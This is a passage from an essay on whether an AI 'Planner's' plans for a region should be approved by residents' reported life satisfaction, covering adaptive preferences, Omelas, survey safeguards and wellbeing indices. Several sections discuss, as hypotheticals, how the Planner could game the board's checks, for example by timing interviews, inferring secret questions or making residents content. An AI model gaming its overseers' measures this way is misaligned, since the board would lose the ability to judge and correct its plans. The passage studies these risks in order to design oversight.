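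Khader warns outsiders about three mistakes. One is to assume that a person wants what she has chosen, when she may only be making the best of bad options. Another is to overlook the trade-offs people face. Khader discusses a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because refusing could endanger both her income and her physical safety. She cares about her health, and a lecture on self-respect would not help her. The third is to mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. A board that has never lived among AI companions could easily make this mistake about the region.

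Khader wants outsiders to start with a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and then work out with the people affected what it means for them and what should change. This lets residents tell the board that it has misunderstood them. But a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Khader herself finds it hard to deal with people who really don't want to flourish. The reviewer also questions why a sensible choice made under bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference, since the fault then lies in the options.

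### Whether any test is neutral

Ideally, the board would have a test that doesn't replace residents' values with its own. Elster's account seems to provide one, since the test depends only on how a preference arose, not on whether its object is good. But people can adapt unconsciously in harmless cases too, so the test would also reject the preferences of people who are better off for having adapted.

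Another suggestion, associated with the philosopher Ben Colburn, is that the problem is covert influence. The board could test for this by explaining to residents how their tastes came about and seeing whether they kept them. If a woman learned that her companion had spent years steering conversations away from travel, she might want to travel. But open influence can also do harm, since a plan could include publicly teaching children to expect very little.

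The board could also let people try both ways of life. For example, it could choose volunteers by lot, send 1,000 residents to live outside the region for five years, and bring 1,000 outsiders in. It would then ask everyone where they want to live from now on.

| Residents who want to stay outside | Outsiders who want to stay in the region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Most people who know both prefer life outside |
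| 20% | 80% | Most people who know both prefer life under the plan |
| 80% | 80% | People get attached to wherever they live |

The first result would count heavily against the plan even if residents had rated their lives 8.3 before they left. It would also not depend on the board's opinion of universities or AI companions. But some of the board's values would still affect how it interprets people's choices. If life in the region included an addictive drug, the outsiders might choose to stay for that reason, and the board would want to ignore their choice. To do so, it would have to decide which experiences improve people's judgement and which impair it.

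No available test seems to avoid such decisions completely. The board can still rely less on its own tastes by intervening only over basic needs such as food, health and physical safety, which people from different cultures mostly agree on. It would then have little basis for intervening in a region whose healthy, well-fed residents had stopped caring about knowledge.

### Being satisfied with a life that goes badly

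People can reasonably be satisfied with lives that are going badly, even if their standards haven't fallen. The philosopher Daniel Haybron makes this argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) sets out in some detail.

People care about many things, such as their work, their children and their health, and there is often no right way to add them up. A woman whose career is going well and whose marriage is failing could reasonably call her life a 4 or a 7. She also has to decide how good a life must be to count as satisfactory, and her values may not settle this either. She might reasonably be satisfied with a life she rates a 2, or require a 9.

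Since her values leave her answer largely open, other considerations can reasonably influence it. She may think that people should be grateful for what they have, or that being too easily satisfied makes them complacent. She may want to comfort herself. Her perspective can also change. She may be satisfied with her life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, and neither answer would be a mistake.

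Haybron's best example is a man with cancer who becomes more satisfied with his life after his diagnosis because he now cares more about gratitude and fortitude. He can also believe that he is worse off than before without contradicting himself, because he can know that his life is going badly and still be glad to have it.

Suppose people in one country rate how well their lives are going at 3 out of 10 and consider 2 good enough, while people in another rate theirs at 6 and want 8. People in the first country will report more satisfaction, even though their lives are going worse by their own values.

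The man with cancer differs from the fox because he still wants to be healthy. Bruckner's test wouldn't detect a problem, because the man fully endorses his gratitude. Telling him the facts wouldn't reveal one either. Asking him a different question would help, such as how well his life is going for him. The ladder question may come closer to this than a satisfaction question, because it doesn't ask whether a life is good enough. But people would still have to decide how to weigh the different parts of their lives.

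Life satisfaction ratings still fall when people lose their jobs and help to predict what people do next, so Haybron's argument doesn't show that they are arbitrary in practice. The argument matters most when a plan changes people's attitudes. A plan that made residents more grateful could raise their average rating without making their lives go better by their own standards, and the residents might agree that their ratings had risen even though their lives had not improved.

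### Who isn't in the average

The approval rule counts only people who answer the survey. The plan may most affect children who are too young to answer, since the AI companions would educate them. The board could ask their parents, but the parents' answers may reflect how convenient they find the companions. The board could also wait until the children grow up, but they would then judge their childhoods by standards they had learned from the companions.

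People outside the region don't answer the survey either. If the machines need metals from a mine that poisons a river abroad, the harm lowers the score only to the extent that it makes residents less satisfied. The British interviews suggest that people rarely think of strangers when they rate their lives, so the effect would probably be tiny.

The board has to decide before later generations exist to answer surveys. If the plan uses up the region's groundwater by year sixty, every resident could still answer 9 in year thirty and be right about her own life. Extending the forecast to year sixty would help, but would require more guesswork about how people would answer.

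Animals can never answer a survey. Researchers can study their stress hormones, their injuries and the conditions they try to escape as evidence of how they fare, but this evidence doesn't provide a rating from 0 to 10 that the board could add to the residents' answers.

The AI companions raise the opposite problem, because they could answer the question fluently. Nobody knows whether such systems have experiences. If they do, the region may contain millions of beings whose welfare the plan affects. But a developer can train a model to call itself content whatever its condition, and researchers have made models report more happiness by showing them images that look like noise. If the survey included the companions, the average could therefore rise without the board learning anything about their welfare.

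### When a few people pay for the average

Ursula K. Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child locked in a filthy basement room. If anyone comforted the child, the city's happiness would end. The citizens learn about the child when they are young. Most are horrified at first but gradually accept it, telling themselves that the child is by now too damaged to enjoy freedom. A few leave the city and never return.

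If Omelas had 100,000 citizens who all rated their lives 9, and the child answered 0, including the child would lower the average by less than a ten-thousandth of a point. The citizens already know about the child, so telling them the truth wouldn't lower their ratings. The people most troubled by the arrangement leave, which removes their answers from the survey.

Suppose that under one plan, all two million residents rate their lives 7.9. Under another, a security system predicts who will commit crimes and confines 20,000 people to their homes without a trial. Everyone else feels safer and answers 8.0. The average under the second plan depends on whether the confined people are surveyed and how they answer.

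| | Everyone else | Confined people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody confined | 7.9 | None | 7.90 |
| Confined people are miserable | 8.0 | 2 | 7.94 |
| Confined people have learned to expect little | 8.0 | 6 | 7.98 |
| The survey leaves confined people out | 8.0 | Not asked | 8.00 |

In all three versions, a board that picks the highest average approves the confinement. A gain of 0.1 for nearly two million people outweighs a loss of 5.9 for 20,000. The plan's average is higher when its victims are resigned to their confinement, and highest when the survey leaves them out.

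The board could give extra weight to low ratings, for example by averaging the logarithms of the ratings. It would then narrowly reject the confinement if the victims answered 2 (2.066, against 2.067 without confinement), but approve it if they answered 6 (2.077). A rule that no group may average below 4 would fail in the same way. Such rules protect people who are dissatisfied, so they would not protect victims who are no longer very dissatisfied.

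Sen's criticism of utilitarianism applies here. A utilitarian who only adds up welfare takes no direct interest in how it is distributed, and values rights only for their effects on it. Someone who believes in rights would say the 20,000 have a complaint because the authorities confined them without a trial. They would still have that complaint if they all answered 8, although their suffering makes it more serious.

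### The utilitarian's reply

A utilitarian can fairly object that the approval rule isn't her view. Utilitarians have generally wanted to count everyone whose welfare an action affects, wherever and whenever they live, and many include animals. The poisoned river and the dry wells would therefore count against the plan. On this view, the board's mistake was to survey only some of the beings who matter.

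That answers the objection about missing beings, but the board would then need numbers a survey can't provide. Suppose a plan raises residents' satisfaction by 0.1 points each, or 200,000 points a year in total, partly through cheap meat that requires an extra 20 million chickens a year. If each chicken lives for six weeks, that adds about 2.3 million years of chicken life annually. If a year of such a life is as bad as losing 0.1 points of human satisfaction for a year, the chickens lose 230,000 points and the plan does more harm than good. If it is only half as bad, they lose 115,000 and the plan does more good than harm. Biologists can narrow down what a chicken feels, but comparing that with a resident's satisfaction also takes a moral judgement.

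Counting everyone doesn't answer the objection about rights either, since the child in Omelas would still be one among many. Utilitarians usually reply that real cities don't work like Omelas. Officials who can lock people up without a trial will lock up the wrong people, frighten everybody else and usually go on to lock up more than 20,000, so a society that respects rights will be happier in the long run. This is plausible for most policies that people have tried, but it is less reassuring when the Planner can search through thousands of plans for the highest score, because the search could find the rare cases in which wronging a few people does raise the total.

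The board could add a question asking residents whether the confinement is fair. A large majority against the plan would be a good reason to reject it, but a majority in favour would be much weaker evidence that the plan wrongs nobody, since most people in Omelas know about the child and choose to stay.

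## What reported satisfaction can still be used for when approving plans

A board that gives up the approval rule can still learn from what residents say about their lives. If most of them reported being miserable, it would be reckless to ignore them and continue. The board can use their answers for something less than approval, or combine them with other evidence. Each option deals with only some of the seven assumptions.

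### Stopping when scores are low

The simplest change is to treat high and low scores differently. A low forecast, or a fall in ratings after the plan starts, would be a reason to stop, while a high score would only allow the board to keep examining the plan.

Reported satisfaction is more useful for rejecting plans than for approving them if bad plans get high scores more often than good plans get low ones. Suppose half of all plans are good, and that 90% of good plans and 60% of bad plans score above 7. A plan that scores above 7 then has a 60% chance of being good, only slightly up from 50%. A plan that scores 7 or lower has a 20% chance of being good.

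A board that uses scores this way doesn't have to assume that satisfaction means a good life or that the survey covers everything that matters, because it never treats a high score as proof that a plan is good. It also selects less strongly, which reduces how much forecast errors inflate the scores of the plans it picks. In the earlier example where forecast errors vary as much as the plans do, the top-scoring plan of 1,000 looks 2.3 standard deviations better than it is, while a plan picked at random from the better-scoring half looks only about 0.6 better. But the Planner can undo this reduction by searching for high scores before it submits any plans.

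The board can still miss harm, because people who have learned to expect little may not lower their ratings. It can also get false alarms. If it checks twenty groups of residents separately, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get at least one about 64% of the time even when nothing has changed.

Rising standards are a more serious problem. A good plan can lower ratings, as in the earlier example of better schools and more travel. A woman who learns that men earn more for the same work may also become less satisfied, but it would be perverse to stop telling women what men earn. If such effects are common enough that 40% of good plans score below 7, good plans score low as often as the bad plans in the example, and the board learns nothing from a low score.

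The board should therefore respond to a low score by pausing the plan's expansion and investigating, not by automatically cancelling the plan. If ratings fall while daily moods and health improve, a likely explanation is that people's standards have risen, and calibration questions could help check this. If moods and health also get worse, the board has a much stronger case for stopping the plan.

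### Keeping the survey from the Planner

The Planner shouldn't run the survey, employ the interviewers or see individual answers. Survey staff should report only to the board, which would also protect residents who are afraid to answer honestly.

These staff could also take some inexpensive precautions that *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) recommends to survey organisations. They could ask questions in random order, put neutral questions before the one about life satisfaction, and publish how many attempts it took to reach each person.

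The number of attempts matters because most people may never answer. The UK's national wellbeing survey had a response rate of only 17% in early 2023. In American data, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin found essentially no difference in happiness between the men and women who were easiest to reach, but among those who were harder to reach, men were happier than women. A Planner in charge of the interviewers could therefore change the results without falsifying any answers, by deciding when they stop calling.

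The board could also keep some questions secret from the Planner, as examiners do with students. If life satisfaction rose but answers to secret questions about friendship and health didn't improve, the Planner might have raised one number without improving much else. Daniel Benjamin's team has a list of more than 2,000 aspects of wellbeing, according to UCLA Anderson Review, so the board could draw twenty at random each year.

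Keeping questions secret has limits. Each time the board rejects a plan because of a secret question, the Planner can infer something about the question. A capable Planner could also predict that someone will eventually ask about friendship. And a drug that made residents content with everything would raise their scores on the secret questions as well as the public ones.

Independent staff and secret questions make honest answers more likely and make it harder for the Planner to aim at the measure. These safeguards don't show whether residents have changed how they use the scale, got used to a loss, or become satisfied with bad lives.

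### Trials that can be undone

A trial can correct some of the error that comes from picking the highest of many forecasts, because a forecaster's mistake won't raise residents' actual answers. In the earlier example, a trial of the winning plan would tend to show 7.9 instead of the 8.3 that was forecast. But if the plan raises answers by lowering residents' standards, residents of the trial towns will report high satisfaction too.

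The number of towns matters more than the number of people surveyed. Suppose town averages typically shift by 0.3 points for local reasons, such as a factory closing. With ten towns in each group, the difference between the groups will typically shift by 0.3 × √(2/10) = 0.13 points by chance. With two towns in each group, it will typically shift by 0.3 points, no matter how many residents answer. A small trial can also miss rare disasters. If the plan gives one resident in 10,000 a dangerous mental breakdown, a trial with 5,000 people has about a 61% chance of including no such case, though there would be about 200 cases across the full region.

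*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a trial design that the board could copy. In its hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, one business unit at a time. Units still waiting for the system serve as a comparison for those that already have it.

This comparison ends when the last town joins the plan. If the region's last towns waited one year, the board would learn about one year's effects. To learn about year ten, it would need some towns to wait ten years, and their residents might object if the plan seemed to be going well elsewhere. Those residents would also know the plan was coming, so excitement or dread could change their ratings before it arrived.

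The board also has to keep each trial reversible, which costs money. Former employers would have to be ready to take people back, and schools would have to keep human teachers in practice. The best way to find out whether a town can go back is to end the plan in a few trial towns. Trials replace part of the forecast with measured answers, but the board still has to decide what those answers mean.

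### Asking people who have known both lives

Towns that leave the plan would contain people who have lived both with and without it. The board could ask them which life they would choose, as in the earlier exchange of residents and outsiders. The philosopher John Stuart Mill used a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he argued that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer.

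Mill saw that some people know both kinds of pleasure and still sink into the lower kind. He thought they had usually lost the capacity for the higher one because their work and company gave them no chance to exercise it. People could easily lose that capacity under the plan. But the board could also use this explanation as an excuse to dismiss any judge who disagrees with it. And since nobody can grow up both with and without an AI companion, nobody can compare the two from experience.

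When residents and outsiders disagree about life in the region, the board needs to know whether they are using the scale differently. Benjamin and colleagues describe a test by Heather Lacey and her team. Patients rated life with their own disease higher than people without the disease did, but the two groups gave the same ratings to life with other diseases. If the patients had simply tended to give higher ratings, they should have rated life with the other diseases higher too. The board could ask residents and outsiders to rate several ways of life. If they disagreed only about the region, differences in how they use the scale would be an unlikely explanation, though the board still wouldn't know who was right.

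Outsiders who have read a full description of the plan may still misjudge what life under it would feel like. They are more useful on questions that don't depend on that feeling, such as whether it is fair to confine people without a trial or poison a river abroad. The outsiders consulted should include people who live along the river.

The board can measure residents' informed satisfaction by asking them again after they have learned the relevant facts. Residents should also be free to leave. If a resident would lose her income by leaving, her decision to stay is weak evidence about the plan, so the board could let people keep the income for five years after they leave. Even then, she may stay because her mother lives there. Few departures would therefore be only weak evidence that people are living well, though many would be a clear warning.

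These judges can help the board spot changes in how residents use the rating scale, losses that residents have stopped minding, and harm to outsiders. They can't speak for animals or future generations, and they don't help predict how an untried plan will turn out.

### When people choose something less satisfying

Even well-informed people don't always choose the life they expect to find most satisfying. The best evidence comes from American medical students. Near the end of their studies, they rank the residencies (hospital training programmes) where they interviewed, and a computer matches students to programmes using the rankings from both sides. Students have months to think about their rankings, and the system gives almost none of them a reason to misstate what they want.

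In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and three co-authors surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after they had submitted their programme rankings but before they knew the results. Each student predicted her happiness, life satisfaction and step on the ladder for each of her top four programmes, and rated each programme on nine features, including location, prestige and expected stress. The researchers compared how much each feature mattered for the rankings with how much it mattered for the predictions.

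Prestige and the wishes of the student's partner counted for more in the rankings than in any of the predictions, and social life counted for less. Life satisfaction and the ladder came closer to the rankings than happiness did. Combining several questions came no closer to the rankings overall than using one of these two.

Mistaken forecasts can't explain the gap between the students' rankings and their predicted satisfaction, because each student based both on the same beliefs. The students seem to have wanted some things for reasons other than their own satisfaction. The survey may have understated the gap, since students predicted their satisfaction soon after repeating their rankings and may have tried to make the two consistent.

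Still, UCLA Anderson Review reports that the rankings matched predicted happiness and life satisfaction about 70% to 80% of the time. That agreement may not be enough to support the approval rule, because nobody had designed the residencies to make students predict high satisfaction. A Planner that searched for high forecasts would be much more likely to find the plans on which satisfaction and choice disagree.

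The gap also seems wider for major decisions. In the team's earlier survey of hypothetical choices, people nearly always chose the free snack they expected to enjoy more, but their choices matched their predictions less often for colleges and careers. A thirty-year plan for a region is a bigger decision than any of these.

Choices can be mistaken too. *Medical residency match applicants undervalue factors that predict stress and burnout* surveyed two graduating classes at a Californian university, and its title states its conclusion. A student who picks a famous hospital over an easier life may know what she wants, or she may not realise how exhausted she will be. If the people who would live under a plan reject it despite expecting to be very satisfied, the board should ask them why before siding with either their choice or their prediction.

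### Weighting parts of life by what people would choose

Benjamin's team has proposed replacing the single question with an index that covers many parts of life and weights each by how much people want it:

index = m_1 × w_1 + m_2 × w_2 + …

Here w_1 is a person's rating of one part of her life, such as her health, and m_1 is how much she values a small improvement in it.

To estimate the weights, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics. They then asked more than 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in a few aspects, such as one offering slightly better health and another offering slightly more freedom. The researchers varied the differences at random to work out how much each aspect affected people's choices.

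Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights. But people gave at least as much weight to several things that surveys ask about less often, including their family's wellbeing, security, living morally and having choices. In another part of the survey, they voted on policies that would affect everyone in the country, and there they gave freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power the largest weight in the whole survey.

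An index like this could detect problems that life satisfaction misses. If the plan separated people from their friends and they rated their friendships as poor, the index would count the loss even after they had stopped minding it. It could also give a lower score to the plan that confines 20,000 people, if other residents recognised the confinement as an abuse of power. The Planner would find it harder to raise the index by sacrificing something people value. But the weights can also justify things the board might dislike. People gave little weight to knowledge, skills and understanding the world, so the index might easily favour closing the universities.

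The index is also reliable only for small changes, because the weights depend on what people already have. Suppose a woman's wellbeing is her friendship rating multiplied by her comfort rating, and both ratings start at 5. A small gain in either is worth the same to her, so the index adds the two ratings with equal weight, giving 5 + 5 = 10. A plan that lowers friendship to 1 and raises comfort to 10 would increase the index to 11, but her wellbeing would fall from 25 to 10.

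In this example, a fall in the index is more informative than a rise. Any two ratings that add up to less than 10 also multiply to less than 25, so a fall in the index always means she is worse off. This holds more generally if the weights come from her starting point and she prefers a balance of goods to extremes. The case for stopping when scores are low is therefore stronger with this index than with life satisfaction, provided the ratings and weights are right.

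Benjamin and colleagues say it is "surely wrong" to assume that hypothetical choices reveal people's true preferences without bias, partly because people favour whatever sounds respectable. Their sample of Americans was varied but not representative. The list has to include everything people care about without counting anything twice, and people may use the scale differently for each item. The board would also have to decide whether the weights should come from today's residents or from residents in year thirty, who may have learned what to want from their companions. Benjamin doesn't think the index is ready for use in policy.

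### Proposals for AI systems that serve wellbeing

Several recent papers want AI systems to aim at people's long-term wellbeing, and the same assumptions can be used to test them.

Anderson and colleagues propose offering the wellbeing version of a chatbot as an optional mode. Users could ask the system to carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them, and they could always overrule it. The company would measure outcomes such as regret by following up with willing users days or weeks later. Studies of the mode could also use established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction With Life Scale.

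Users who dislike the mode can leave it. But if the measures prove valid, Anderson and colleagues would eventually use the follow-ups to train the system as well as to evaluate it. The system would then be learning to produce the answers used to evaluate it. It might reduce a user's regret by giving her better advice, or by persuading her that she never had a better option. The company could avoid some of this problem by keeping certain questions out of training. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of the mode.

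In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe flourishing as including health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and would let people and communities decide what a system should help them achieve.

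This avoids assuming that satisfaction is what makes every life good. But if a companion has taught someone to want little, letting her set its goals won't help her much. It's also easier for each user to choose a personal assistant's goals than for two million residents to choose the goals of one plan. Laukkonen and colleagues favour many centres of oversight, which might mean letting towns adopt different plans. They present a research agenda and leave much of the defining and testing of its targets to future work.

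Ruan and colleagues offer the most detailed rules for approval. They would measure physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, combining survey answers with records of things such as sickness absence, volunteering and air quality. A project's "return on flourishing" is the improvement in these measures divided by the resources it uses. A positive return is necessary for approval but not sufficient, and a project should ordinarily also meet four other conditions:

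- No important kind of wellbeing falls below a level agreed beforehand.
- No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The project does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

These conditions would catch several of the earlier problems. The homes, jobs and relocation plans each had the highest reported satisfaction at a different survey date, so none would clearly pass the test of holding up in other time periods. The confinement plan would fail because of what it does to 20,000 people, as long as someone counted them and didn't judge their loss only by their reported satisfaction.

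However, a board that picked the plan with the highest return could choose badly. A plan that improves flourishing by 1 point for £1 million has twice the return of one that improves it by 10 points for £20 million, even though it does much less good. The paper also proposes building flourishing into AI systems' own objectives and giving it more weight as economies become richer. A Planner with that objective would search for high scores on the same measures the board uses to check it. Ruan and colleagues warn against letting a system maximise the score on its own, and say that no field trial has tested their framework.

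### Which safeguards help with which assumptions

In the table, "helps" means that a safeguard reduces a problem without eliminating it, or makes the board rely less on the assumption.

| Assumption | Stopping on low scores | Independent survey | Reversible trials | Other judges | Weights from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers record considered judgements | – | Helps | – | – | – |
| The same number means the same satisfaction | – | – | – | Helps | – |
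| Satisfaction moves with how lives go | – | – | – | Helps | Helps |
| Someone can forecast the answers | – | – | Helps | – | – |
| The link to good lives survives selection | Helps | Helps | Helps | – | Helps |
| Satisfaction means a good life | Helps | – | – | Helps | Helps |
| The survey covers all that matters | Helps | – | – | Helps | Helps |
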